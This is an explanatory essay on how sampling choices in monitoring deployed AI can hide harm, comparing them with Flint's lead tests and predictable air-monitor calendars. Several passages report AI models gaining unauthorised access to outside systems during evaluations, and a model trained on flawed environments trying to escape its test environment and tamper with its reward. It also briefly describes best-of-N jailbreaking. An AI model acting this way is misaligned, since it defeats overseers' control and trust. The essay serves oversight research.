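# Who controls the sampling protocol when AI deployments are monitored for harm

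## What a sampling protocol is and how deployed AI is monitored

Companies that run AI systems keep records of what those systems do, search some of the records for signs of harm, and report part of what they find. Regulators, customers and researchers mostly see only the report. Its figures can be correct for every record reviewed and still give a wrong picture of the system, because they depend on which records were chosen. A sampling protocol is the set of rules for what to record, which records to draw and when, how to examine them, and which results to count.

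To see what the basic sampling terms mean, suppose a librarian wants to know how many of her library's 10,000 books have torn or missing pages. All 10,000 books are the population, meaning everything the check should describe. On the day of the check, readers have 2,000 of them at home. The 8,000 left on the shelves are the sampling frame, the part of the population she can draw from. She takes down 400 of these at random, a sampling rate of 5%, and finds damage in 8, so she reports a damage rate of 2%.

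She judged all 400 books correctly. But the books out on loan are the popular ones, which wear out faster. If 300 of the 2,000 borrowed books are damaged, along with 160 of the 8,000 on the shelves, then the prevalence (the share of the whole population with the fault) is 460 in 10,000, or 4.6%. A bigger sample from the shelves would not have helped, because she would still have reported 2% after checking all 8,000 books there.

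She might also treat picture books as a stratum, a part of the population that she samples separately at its own rate, say one in five, because small children tend to damage them. This is sensible as long as she weights picture books in the overall damage rate only in proportion to their number. If the town sets the library's budget by its damage rate, the librarian draws and reports the samples the town uses to judge her own library. This is self-monitoring, the usual arrangement for AI. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found that regulations, standards and governance frameworks typically make the organisations that develop, provide or deploy AI systems mainly responsible for monitoring them.

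### One transcript and eight decisions

A person might spend several days asking a software firm's AI assistant how to break into someone else's network. The firm is the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use. A provider supplies the model through an API, a connection that lets one program call another. A transcript is the stored record of one conversation with a model, or of one run of an AI agent. A monitor is a classifier or a second model that reads transcripts and flags those that may show harm, and it may flag this person's. Whether the episode appears in a published figure depends on eight decisions.

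| Step | Decision | Who usually takes it | How it can hide a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Which model, product and contract carry the request | User and deployer | Harmful use moves to a channel that nobody monitors |
| Logging | Which parts of the exchange to write down | Provider and deployer, each for its own systems | The log lacks the tool calls, model version or settings that would show the fault |
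| Retention | How long to keep content, and for which customers | Provider, by agreement with the deployer; sometimes a cloud company | The record disappears before anyone looks or before a pattern builds up |
| Automated flagging | What the monitor looks for, and what score triggers a flag | Provider | Harm outside the categories, or just below the threshold, passes |
| Sampling | Which records go on to review, and at what rate | Provider | Reviewers draw only from flagged records and never meet the monitor's misses |
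| Human review | Who reads, under what guidelines, with how much context | Provider | A reviewer sees one harmless-looking piece of a longer attempt |
| Classification as an incident | What counts, and whether repeats count once or many times | Provider or deployer first, then a regulator or database editor | Near misses drop out; a thousand repeats become one case |
| Report | Which results to release, to whom, and against what total | Provider or deployer, within its legal duties | Readers get a count without knowing how much traffic lay behind it |

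Providers often cannot see the first step. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, held three workshops on monitoring, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) records the participants' complaint that organisations do not know who is using which systems, because employees use personal accounts and devices. If our would-be intruder works from such an account, the employer's monitoring has nothing to examine.

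Logging can also fail because records are scattered. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank's investigators need to know which version of the model was answering, which prompt templates and settings it used, and who had approved them. According to the paper, this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads in many current deployments. The conversation alone would show one bad answer, but not how many other customers had used the same faulty set-up.

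The large providers' retention rules differ. By default, OpenAI generates abuse-monitoring logs for all API use and keeps them for up to 30 days, though approved customers can have their content excluded. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic does not keep API conversations by default, except those with its most capable models, called Covered Models, which require 30 days of retention. When customers use those models through Amazon's or Google's cloud platforms, the retained data stays with the cloud company.

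Providers keep prompts and answers because some misuse shows only across many interactions. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. Any single variation may look like noise. Similarly, someone can plan an intrusion over several days through questions that each sound innocent. Such patterns are hard to see under zero data retention, where the provider stores no prompts or answers after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing safety systems for zero-retention customers evaluate each interaction individually, and previews a system that would look across interactions. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system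 as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), that system would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal.

Retention also affects what a later investigator can sample. Anthropic may keep content flagged by its automated systems for up to two years, even from customers with zero data retention. For consumer accounts, it keeps the classification scores of flagged chats for up to seven years. Unflagged conversations with Covered Models are normally deleted after 30 days. An auditor who arrives three months later to check what the classifiers missed would therefore find mostly flagged conversations.

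Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, has described how it flags, samples and reviews content. Classifiers first assign harm categories and severity levels to prompts and outputs. A second component then scores each customer's pattern of use. The score rises with the frequency and severity of harmful content and with signs of intent, such as repeated jailbreak attempts. Once the system detects such indicators, Microsoft may select a sample of that customer's prompts and outputs for review. By default, another AI model reviews the sample. An employee reviews it if the automated review falls short of a confidence threshold or is unavailable, and employees can open only content that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern.

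The sample is drawn only from conversations that have already been flagged, so it cannot be used to estimate the prevalence of harm across all conversations. Similarly, a librarian who inspected only the books readers had complained about would learn how many complaints were justified, but nothing about damage that nobody had mentioned. The design is good for confirming suspicions and using reviewers' time well, and it protects the privacy of everyone else's conversations. Microsoft also approves some customers with sensitive data for what it calls modified abuse monitoring, which has no human review, and warns that detection may then be less accurate.

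Suppose a reviewer confirms that the assistant wrote working attack code, but the customer lost access before using it. Whether this counts as an incident depends on the definition, and Sidhu and colleagues compare several. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes events of near harm, so it could include this case. The definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and the EU AI Act's narrower definition of a "serious incident" both require that the event lead to harm, so they would exclude it. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, covers one kind of event without realised harm, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and thereby materially increases catastrophic risk. This case doesn't involve such deception. There is also no agreement on whether a failure that recurs in many deployments of one model is one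 incident or many, and this choice alone can change a yearly count by orders of magnitude.

Companies publish little about these choices. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public safety frameworks of eleven developers. Six explicitly described output monitoring, and the other five made general or ambiguous commitments. The comparison covers eight practices, including bug bounties and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), but not sampling rates. Internal practice may well be more thorough than the frameworks suggest. But participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe saw few incentives to report incidents, and pointed out that much of the relevant information is proprietary.

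### Reading everything and reading a sample

Software can check far more traffic than people can, and some monitors now check all traffic of a given kind. In the system card, or safety document, released with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all tool-using inference in the external deployment, which took significant computing power. Tool-using inference means runs in which the model acts through other software, for instance by executing code. The company already had a similar system for its own staff's coding agents. According to IT Brief Australia, that system missed less than 0.1% of traffic, mainly from bespoke or local set-ups.

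Full coverage removes one large source of error, since nobody chooses which transcripts to check and no rare event is missed because it wasn't sampled. Two other sources remain. The first is the sampling frame, because "all" means only what the frame includes, and a frame of tool-using runs leaves out conversations without tools. The missing 0.1% is small but not random, since people who build unusual set-ups may also run unusual tasks in them. The second is the monitor's own error rate. A monitor that reads everything but recognises only half of the harm will report only half of it every month. To learn what it misses, someone has to plant test cases in the traffic or carefully read a sample of the transcripts it passed. Sampling therefore returns at this second stage, where it is easier to overlook.

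Monitoring also depends on the kind of harm. Misuse monitoring looks for people who use an AI system to do harm, and the evidence is largely in the transcripts, which the provider may hold. Incident monitoring looks for events in which a system caused or nearly caused harm. Much of that evidence is held elsewhere, for example by a hospital or a bank customer who may not know that AI was involved. The two overlap, but some cases fall under only one. A request for attack code that the model refuses is attempted misuse but not an incident. The cases Anthropic disclosed in 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security evaluations, were incidents with no malicious user.

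There is no list of incidents to sample from, and so no proper sampling frame. Automated monitors detect only some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. These were service failures, which providers have strong reasons to watch for, so the figure is weak evidence about diffuse harms to the public. Public databases fill part of the gap with news stories and reader submissions, so their contents depend partly on what journalists choose to cover. One workshop participant complained to Rao and colleagues that incident monitoring relies heavily on news coverage.

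### Manipulation, permitted choices and honest gaps

The librarian's 2% damage rate could have several explanations. She may have hidden the worst books in a cupboard before the draw. She may have held the check on the Monday after the yearly repairs, which the town's rules allow. Or perhaps nobody realized that the books on loan were in worse shape. The town could not tell which of these had happened from the figures alone, because each would lower the damage rate and leave the individual inspections correct.

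Deliberate manipulation means changing the sample or the results to mislead, in a way that breaks a rule or contradicts what one has told others. A permitted choice stays within the rules but still makes the result look better, whatever the motive. An honest gap is a part of the population that the people in charge unknowingly left out. Real cases can combine these. In Flint, Michigan, the instructions for collecting tap water and the removal of results both tended to lower the reported lead level, and each step needs to be judged separately.

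AI monitoring has already missed an incident through an honest mistake. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which a model could have reached the internet during a security evaluation, and reported three incidents on July 30, 2026. In August, while assembling material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company had wanted to disclose quickly and had relied on an AI agent to search. That choice is open to criticism, but the company published the omission along with the result.

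Permitted choices are harder to spot because nobody has to conceal them. For example, a provider might exempt many customers from human review and then publish the number of violations its reviewers confirmed. Each exemption lowers that number, which makes the provider look better even if it granted every exemption to protect medical or legal confidentiality.

Once the people in charge learn of an honest gap, leaving it open becomes a choice, and denying it to a regulator may become something worse. The categories therefore depend on what someone knew at the time and what the rules then required. Evidence of that comes from dated protocols, logs of discarded results and internal messages, and seldom from the sample. Punishment suits manipulation, while a permitted choice calls for a better rule and an honest gap for a wider sampling frame.

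### Why environmental monitoring is a useful comparison

Environmental regulators have used self-monitoring for decades. Under the US Clean Water Act of 1972, factories and sewage works with discharge permits generally sample their own wastewater and send the results to the authorities. Inspectors and researchers have measured some of the same water, air and soil themselves, so the two sets of results can be compared. Prosecutors have taken some of the people who falsified samples to court, where emails, logbooks and testimony can help establish intent by showing what a person knew when choosing what to test.

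AI monitoring has no comparable history. Rao and colleagues found that its methods lack trusted standards, and one participant asked how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures are so common. We can at least learn from the older field which parts of a protocol tend to fail and which checks have caught those failures.

The analogy is weaker in two ways. Lead in water has a unit of measurement and a laboratory test, but people still disagree about what an AI incident is. A river also leaves the factory's property, so anyone can sample it downstream, while transcripts stay on the servers of providers, deployers and cloud companies and contain a lot of other people's private information.

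## How lead tests were steered by collection instructions and discarded results

Lead mostly gets into drinking water after the water leaves the treatment plant, from old pipes, solder and taps. Tests at the plant would miss it, so the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires water utilities to test the taps in people's homes under the Lead and Copper Rule of 1991. The 2015 version of the rule covered which homes to test, how to fill the bottle and how to judge a set of results.

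The samples had to come from high-risk homes. At least half had to come from homes with a lead service line, the pipe between the water main and the house, as Pieper, Martin and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Water Lead Levels During the Flint Water Crisis*. Residents usually took the samples themselves. They left the water standing in the pipes for at least six hours so that it could pick up lead, then filled a one-litre bottle with the first water from the kitchen or bathroom tap.

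The utility compared the 90th percentile of its results with the action level of 15 parts per billion (ppb). With 100 samples, the 90th percentile was the 90th lowest result. If it was above the action level, meaning that more than 10% of the samples exceeded 15 ppb, the utility had to warn the public and make the water less corrosive, and might have to replace lead pipes. The test was supposed to give early warning from the highest-risk homes, so the sampling frame was deliberately unrepresentative, and every low-risk home in the sample made a warning less likely.

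### Which homes Flint tested, and how

In April 2014, Flint, a poor Michigan city of about 100,000 people, switched from treated lake water bought from Detroit to the more corrosive Flint River to save money. It didn't add the chemicals that keep lead pipes from corroding. The city tested for lead in two six-month rounds, which the Michigan Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) oversaw, and officially passed both. But residents working with Virginia Tech found a 90th percentile lead level of 26.8 ppb in August 2015.

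Flint reported that every home it tested in its 2014 and 2015 rounds had a lead service line. *The murky tale of Flint's deceptive water data*, by Langkjær-Bain, says officials later admitted that they did not know which homes had one. The ACLU of Michigan obtained the city's records and compared the two rounds. According to its *Lead Astray*, the law required the city to retest the same 100 homes in 2015, but it retested only 13, none of which had exceeded 15 ppb in 2014. The home with the highest 2014 reading, 37 ppb, was not retested. Marc Edwards, the Virginia Tech engineer who worked with the residents, called this cherry-picking.

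The pattern in those 13 homes is weaker evidence than it sounds. Because Flint passed in 2014, at most ten of the 100 homes could have been above 15 ppb. Even if there were ten, a random sample of 13 homes would miss them all about 23% of the time.

On June 25, 2015, five days before the round's deadline, Adam Rosenthal of MDEQ emailed the city's utilities administrator, Michael Glasgow. He wrote that the 39 results so far put Flint over the action level (AL), and that he hoped the city would send 61 more samples and that "they will be below the AL". According to the ACLU, the final 30 homes all tested below it. Seven of them were on a single street where the city had replaced the water main in 2007, and crews commonly replace lead service lines during that work. None of the seven had more than 6 ppb.

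If the ACLU's count is right, at least six of the first 39 results (15% or more) were above 15 ppb, and the late samples lowered that share. The email does not show whether anyone chose that street for its new pipes. One resident said the person who asked for a sample was a neighbour who worked for the water department, and a collector in a hurry might well ask neighbours first.

Flint's instruction sheet also told residents to run the cold water for at least five minutes, then leave it off for at least six hours before taking the sample. The sample still met the rule, because it was the first water drawn after six hours. But running the water beforehand, called pre-flushing, had already cleared out water that may have stood in the lead service line for much longer. This may lower the measured lead level, according to a memo from EPA (2016). The city's bottles also had necks so narrow that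 residents could fill them only from a gently running tap, which probably loosens less lead from the pipes.

The size of pre-flushing's effect on lead readings is uncertain. Langkjær-Bain describes a 2013 study in Chicago in which most sites had higher lead levels without pre-flushing, but the difference was not statistically significant. In New York's schools, about 1% of outlets exceeded 15 ppb when the city flushed beforehand, and about nine times as many did when it retested without flushing. But New York had allowed two hours of flushing, far more than Flint's five minutes.

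Pre-flushing was also legal and common. For *MDEQ officials face criminal charges for common water testing practice*, Michigan Public requested sampling instructions from more than 50 of the state's largest water utilities, and 38 of the 41 that replied told residents to pre-flush. In the summer of 2015, the EPA suggested that Michigan drop the step. State regulators answered that they would do so only if the law required it, but they relented in December. In correspondence published as Chariton's *VICE Investigation on Flint Water Testing Cheating* (2018), the EPA confirmed that the rule still had no specific requirements on pre-flushing. It had none on chain of custody either, so no federal rule required anyone to record who had held a bottle between the tap and the laboratory.

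### The two missing results

Flint tried to collect 100 samples and got 71. MDEQ decided 60 were enough because newer estimates put the city's population below 100,000. SAS's *Quantiles and the Flint water crisis* (2017) lists all 71 results. Sixty-three were at 13 ppb or less, including 13 with no detectable lead. The other eight were 18, 20, 21, 22, 29, 43, 43 and 104 ppb. After the city submitted the results, MDEQ told it to remove the 20 and 104 ppb results.

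| Samples counted | Above 15 ppb | Share above 15 ppb | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 71 | 8 | 11.3% | 18 ppb |
| 70, without the 104 | 7 | 10.0% | 13 ppb |
| 70, without the 20 | 7 | 10.0% | 13 ppb |
| 69, without either | 6 | 8.7% | 13 ppb |

For 71 samples, the position of the 90th percentile is 0.9 × 71 = 63.9. *Beware the Argument*, a post on the statistician's blog Theory meets practice, points out that the rule did not explain what to do with a fraction, because it assumed sample sizes such as 60 or 100. Rounding up always agrees with the "more than 10%" test, so the 64th result counts, which is 18 ppb. For 69 samples, the position is 62.1, so the 63rd result counts, which is 13 ppb. Formulas that interpolate between neighbouring results give slightly different figures for the 69 samples, such as 11.4 ppb in Hardin (2025), *Lead concentration in Flint water samples in 2015*,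 and 12 ppb in Langkjær-Bain's article, but Flint passes by all of them.

Flint had no results between 13 and 18 ppb, so a small change in the sample could move the 90th percentile across the limit. Removing either of the two discarded results would have been enough. With 70 samples, the 90th percentile is the 63rd lowest result, which was 13 ppb. Seven results would still have been over the limit, but that is exactly 10% of 70, and the rule required more than 10%. Michigan Public's *How dropping two of Flint's lead test numbers changed things* (2015) calculated that dropping only one high result would have left 15.5 ppb, which is still too high and would suggest that the state removed exactly as many results as it needed to. That figure is the midpoint between 13 and 18, and the rule did not use midpoints. The number of removals is therefore weak evidence of intent.

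The 69 remaining results could not show that the water was safe either. The 95% confidence interval for their 90th percentile, calculated in SAS, was 8 to 43 ppb. This is the range of values reasonably compatible with so small a sample. The rule did not account for this uncertainty and only required comparing a single figure with 15 ppb.

### The state's defence and the prosecutions

MDEQ's director, Dan Wyant, denied that his department had singled out the high results. According to Michigan Public's *Expert says Michigan officials changed a Flint lead report*, he told reporters that the laboratory drops a test "by definition alone" when it doesn't meet the protocol. The 104 ppb sample came from LeeAnne Walters's home, which had a water filter, and the state excluded homes with filters because they might give low readings. The 20 ppb sample came from a business, and the state said federal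 rules allowed only homes.

Walters replied that she had disabled the filter before the test, on the city's instructions. Even if it had been running, it could only have lowered the reading, so the purpose of the exclusion did not justify discarding the highest result in the city. Elin Betanzo, who had worked in the EPA's drinking water office, said that under the rules a utility should count any site it has sampled, eligible or not.

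The defence would be more convincing if the state had checked the other 69 samples in the same way. Barry Nussbaum, then president of the American Statistical Association, warned in Langkjær-Bain's article about "inliers", faulty measurements that escape notice because they fall within the expected range. Some of Flint's low results may have come from businesses or filtered taps, and many may have come from homes without lead pipes. Removing ten low results would have left six high ones among 59 samples, or 10.2%, so Flint would have failed again, though it would also have been one sample short of the minimum of 60.

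In April 2016, state prosecutors charged Glasgow and two MDEQ officials, Stephen Busch and Mike Prysby. The accusations included telling residents to pre-flush and failing to sample the required high-risk homes. Edwards, although a fierce critic of MDEQ, doubted that the pre-flushing charge would succeed, since the practice was legal. A source close to the investigation told Michigan Public that pre-flushing belonged in the complaint because it was combined with sampling the wrong homes and discarding results. By early 2017, 13 officials faced 43 charges, not all of them about sampling.

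These accusations never went to trial. Several defendants, including all three men first charged, pleaded no contest to misdemeanours. New prosecutors dropped the remaining cases in 2019 to start again. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the single judge who issued the new indictments had no power to do so, and the attorney general's office dropped the last cases in 2023. Pre-flushing was a permitted choice. The claim that every home had a lead service line is harder to excuse, because the city made it without knowing whether it was true. Whether the two removals were manipulation remains disputed.

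### Similar practices elsewhere

Seven years before the Flint email, Rosenthal had suggested another way to get below the action level. Common Dreams, drawing on the Guardian, describes his 2008 email about a condominium complex in Fenton, Michigan, with its own water system. A technician had sampled five of the nearly 45 homes, and one had 115 ppb of lead in its water. Rosenthal recommended taking at least five more samples to "bump out" the high result, since otherwise the residents would have to receive a public notice about lead.

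Taking ten samples instead of five would have let Fenton pass. When one of the smallest systems takes five samples, the rule averages the two highest results, so a reading of 115 ppb puts the figure at 57.5 ppb or more. With ten samples, the 90th percentile is the ninth lowest result, so a single high reading has no effect, however extreme it is. Extra samples are usually useful, but the official proposed these only because the first five had failed. If utilities stop sampling when they pass and continue when they fail, some with a real problem will eventually pass by chance. The email is evidence of how an official thought rather than of a falsified result, because the technician in Fenton took no extra samples and the residents got their notice.

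After the Flint charges, the Guardian asked more than 80 large cities east of the Mississippi for their testing records. Of the 43 that supplied documents, 33 had used methods the EPA advised against, according to Truthdig's *Water Departments to Change Lead-Testing Methods After Investigators Find 'Cheats'*. Some cities told residents to pre-flush, to fill bottles slowly or to remove aerators, the small filters on taps. Philadelphia and Chicago had asked employees to test their own homes. Michigan and New Hampshire advised utilities to allow extra time so that, if they exceeded the limit, they could resample and remove high results.

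The 33 cities are not a random sample, and the share might be higher or lower among the cities that sent nothing. Most of the utilities replied that their state had told them to test this way, that federal guidance was unclear, or that nobody had warned them the methods might miss lead. Where that is true, the official instructions were at fault, and a careful employee who followed them would have produced low results unintentionally.

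### Results right at the limit

Records like Flint's become public only when somebody asks for them, so economists have looked for signs of steering in published results. A utility passes if it reports 15 ppb or less. If utilities nudge their results down to pass, unusually many should report exactly 15 ppb.

*Quantifying Threshold Manipulation in the Presence of Rounding* (Andarge, Ghanem and colleagues, 2025) tested this with EPA records from 2011 to 2020. About 50,000 water systems report their own figures to the agency. Systems above 5 ppb, a limit below the 15 ppb action level, have to keep testing frequently. Reports can heap at a limit because people round numbers, as well as because of steering. Earlier statistical methods assume that honest results would form a smooth curve, so they treat any such heap as suspicious. The new method is designed to separate rounding from steering,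 since a heap at 15 ppb is evidence of steering only as far as it exceeds what rounding would produce.

Before the Flint emergency of 2016, about 3% of medium-sized water systems and 0.5% of small ones reported lead levels rounded exactly to the federal limit, which the researchers consider unlikely to have happened by chance. The suspicious small systems were concentrated in Alabama, while the medium-sized ones were spread across the country. After 2016 the pattern almost disappeared. UMass Amherst's announcement, *Questionable Lead Reporting for Drinking Water Virtually Vanished After Flint Water Crisis*, says that the study does not allege deliberate fraud.

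The timing suggests that public attention changed how utilities test or report, but the EPA also issued new guidance in 2016, and the two effects are hard to separate. The percentages also don't measure all steering. For example, Flint's corrected figure was 13 ppb or less, depending on the formula, so it would not have been part of any cluster of results at 15 ppb.

### What the revised rules changed

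The EPA revised the Lead and Copper Rule in 2021 and again in 2024. According to CDM Smith's *Tap Sampling Guidance for LCRR Compliance*, a consultancy's summary of the 2021 version, utilities may no longer tell residents to pre-flush or to remove aerators, and must supply wide-mouth bottles. Residents with lead service lines now fill five bottles in a row. The first litre comes mostly from the tap and indoor plumbing. Utilities test the fifth for lead because it is more likely to have stood in the service line.

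Under the 2024 revision, utilities must count the higher of the two lead results at these homes. They must also tell the state how many customers refused to take part or didn't respond, as EPA's *Tap Sampling Requirements* explains. The action level is due to fall to 10 ppb in 2027. The utilities' trade association has sued to block the 2024 rule, according to NRDC's *Worrisome Lead Levels in Drinking Water Systems*.

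These changes remove much of the freedom that Flint used when collecting samples. Lowering the action level protects more people, but the outcome still depends on a single figure. A utility just above 10 ppb will have the same reason to look for a sample it can discard as a utility just above 15 ppb has today.

### Exclusions in AI monitoring

Collection instructions can distort AI monitoring much as they distorted Flint's lead tests, even when the transcripts, like the water samples, are genuine. If a provider tells its reviewers to read only the model's final answer in each transcript, they may judge every answer correctly and still miss an AI agent that deleted a customer's files, because the deletion appears only in the tool calls.

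Limits can create the same temptation. If a company had to notify a regulator once it confirmed more than ten serious cases in a quarter, the eleventh case would get much more scrutiny than the fifth, and someone would probably find a reason to reclassify it. Researchers could hardly use the method of Andarge and colleagues to detect this, because that study had thousands of utilities reporting against the same limits, and only a handful of companies run the most capable models.

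The nearest documented AI case to Flint's discarded results comes from training rather than deployment. Anthropic trains its models partly in reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks that reward a model for success. Some are flawed, for example because the model can get the reward by cheating. Automated monitors flag suspect environments, and a person decides what to do about each flag. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) disclosed that reviewers had in some cases dismissed these flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

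The reviewers were under pressure because by spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for various problems, and reinstated those only after repairs. To learn what such flaws can do, it also deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that invited cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and tampered with its own reward. The flaws were more concentrated than in normal training, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm came from wrongly dismissing flags.

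Nothing suggests that these reviewers wanted to mislead anyone, and dismissing false alarms is part of their job. Anthropic volunteered the information and is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. But it gave no count, so outsiders can't tell how often reviewers wrongly dismissed flags. As in Flint, the process is also biased, because reviewers who look only at flagged items can lower the number of known problems but never raise it. To balance this, someone would have to recheck a random share of the dismissed flags.

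Suppose an AI provider reviews 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts and has promised to act if more than 1% show serious harm. Reviewers find 12, or 1.2%. Somebody then notices that three of the 12 came from the company's own test accounts, which don't belong in a study of customers. Removing those three leaves 9 in 997, or 0.9%, which is under the limit. But test accounts produced 250 of the 1,000 transcripts, and removing all of them leaves 9 in 750, which is 1.2% again. Excluding test accounts was reasonable, but the provider was wrong to exclude only their harmful transcripts.

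### Fixing the rules in advance

The grounds for exclusion have to be written down, and every sample checked against them, before anyone has seen a result. MDEQ maintained that its exclusions followed existing rules, but they were still disputed because it removed the two samples after the results were in. Flint could have asked about filters and business addresses before it handed out the bottles. An AI provider can remove test accounts, duplicates and corrupted records before its reviewers start reading, or give the job to someone who can't see which transcripts the reviewers marked as harmful.

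Some faults are found only after the review. A provider might learn, for example, that a software error copied one conversation 40 times. It can remove the duplicates even though nobody foresaw the error, and publish the figures with and without the excluded records. In Flint, the public would then have seen both 18 ppb and 13 ppb.

The provider should also publish a log of its exclusions, giving the date, the rule applied, the person or team responsible and each record's result. For AI transcripts, a harm category and a severity score would be enough to describe the result, without any of the user's words. The log would let readers see whether the discarded records were mostly ones that showed harm, though it couldn't show that an exclusion was justified. It would have to include dismissed flags, since dismissing a flag also removes a case from the count.

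Flint itself provides a partial precedent. Michigan DEQ's *90th Percentile Lead & Copper Calculation* explains how the state arrived at the city's official figure for the first half of 2018. The state compiled it after many questions about how to decide which samples were valid.

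## Checks that the monitored party can foresee

A monitored party that knows when a check will take place, or what the inspector will look for, can behave well for the check and differently the rest of the time. The inspector can then get a wrong picture even if every sample is genuine, the sampling rules were written in advance, and nobody discards a bad result.

If a monitored party behaves differently when or where it expects a check, detecting this requires a second measurement, taken at times or places that the official check leaves out. Satellites provide one for air pollution in the United States.

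### Air monitors on a published calendar

The Clean Air Act requires US counties to keep the fine particles in their air below national limits. The EPA judges each county by the readings of fixed monitors. In a county that fails, factories need stricter permits, new plants have to install the cleanest technology whatever it costs, and the state can lose federal highway money.

Many of the monitors collect particles on a filter, which a technician has to fetch and send to a laboratory. To save money, the EPA let many sites run only one day in six. It estimated in 1993 that this cut the yearly cost of a site from about $41,000 to $21,000. The sites all followed the same calendar, which the EPA put on its website before each year began.

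Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used NASA satellite data to study the air on the other five days. The satellite passed over at about 10:30 every morning, whether or not the monitor below was running, and measured how much particles in the air dimmed the sunlight. The study covers 1,193 sites on the six-day schedule from 2001 to 2013.

The calendar allows an unusually clean comparison because weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, and in a seven-day week the monitored day falls on every day of the week in turn. If nobody reacted to the calendar, pollution should have been the same on average on monitored and unmonitored days. It was roughly level across the five unmonitored days and dropped sharply on the monitored one. On average, it was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends.

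Zou also found no gap where nobody had a reason to react. This was true of sites that measured every day, and of more than 800 sites that measure other hazardous pollutants, mostly on the same six-day calendar, but have no legal limit to meet. The most convincing test used 490 sites that closed during the study, because the national calendar still showed which days they would have monitored. The gap was about 2.1% while these sites were running and disappeared after they closed. Pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored and hardly changed on the others, which suggests that people had been cutting pollution on monitored days rather than postponing it to the next day.

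A gap of 1.6% makes little difference by itself, because the monitor's average is then only about 1.3% too low. But the gap exceeded 7% when a county's fine-particle level in the previous month had been above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, then the limit for the long-run average. There was almost no gap when the air had recently been good. If a 7% gap persisted, a county whose monitor averaged 14.5 would have a true average of 15.3, and it would pass when it should have failed. This conversion is rough, because the satellite measures the whole column of air and the monitor measures only the air near the ground.

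### Who could have coordinated the cuts

One factory among many has little influence on a county's pollution reading, and factories don't usually have last month's monitor results. Local governments have those results and share the consequences if the county fails to meet air quality standards, so Zou examined "Action Days", when local agencies warn of bad air and ask residents to drive less and save energy.

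The data contain 6,232 such warnings from 2004 to 2013. A warning was about 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day than on an unmonitored one. The chance of a warning on any given day is only about 1%, so the calendar influenced about 100 warnings. The six-day cycles with a warning had pollution gaps of 5% to 7%.

Such warnings are legal, and they help. The study cites earlier research that found they reduced traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area by 3% to 3.5%. An agency that issues one on a smoggy day is doing its job, whether or not monitoring is scheduled that day. It lets people down when they breathe similar air on an unmonitored day and get no warning.

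A hundred warnings in ten years can't account for the whole gap, and the evidence about the rest is indirect. Counties with the largest gaps were more likely to have many jobs in wood products. Wood plants run at about 60% of capacity, so they have some choice over their busy days, while coal power stations often run around the clock. This pattern would fit either a local government asking factories to slow down on certain days or plant managers checking the calendar themselves.

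### The Inspector General's evaluation

In September 2025, the EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, published *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring*. The report compared air quality around monitoring sites on days the sites were online with days they were offline. It relied mainly on a model that estimates fine-particle pollution for each square kilometre from satellite data, weather and surface measurements.

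The office checked 877 sites individually, using data from 2016 to 2020. Of the 423 sites that ran intermittently, 151 (35.7%) had significantly worse air on average when they were offline, and only 17 had significantly worse air when they were online. Of the 609 daily sites, which should go offline only for maintenance and other interruptions, 22 had significantly worse air when they were offline and 24 when they were online.

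This imbalance is better evidence than the 35.7%, because random error should push about as many sites one way as the other. It seems to have done so among the daily sites, but the intermittent sites split nine to one.

The evaluation's results conflict with the earlier study's, however. Across all sites that ran every third day, the office found that pollution averaged about 9% higher on offline days. Its equivalent analysis of sites that ran every sixth day was inconclusive. Zou found a clear gap at the six-day sites, but a gap of less than 0.3%, not statistically significant, at the three-day sites. The two studies cover different periods, and Zou's comparison is stronger. Zou got the same result with and without adjusting for season, weekday and weather. The office made no such adjustments in its averages and did not exclude wildfires, and it acknowledges in its appendix that these weaknesses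 may make the estimates inaccurate. Its model also uses data from surface monitors, so it is less independent of the network than a satellite is. The 9% is therefore a weak estimate, and the site-by-site results are most useful as a list of places to investigate.

The EPA Office of Inspector General also considered another possible explanation, that the state and local agencies running the monitors avoid taking readings on bad days. An agency that expects a bad day could schedule maintenance for it and enter a code giving the reason for the missing reading. The EPA rarely checks these codes. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's air agency, it examined about 20 data points. The office estimated that this agency would file about 446,000 for fine particles alone over the three years that an audit covers. Almost 3,000 of those would be codes for missing readings. The office found no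 improper use of the codes, but with so few checks the EPA would be unlikely to notice any.

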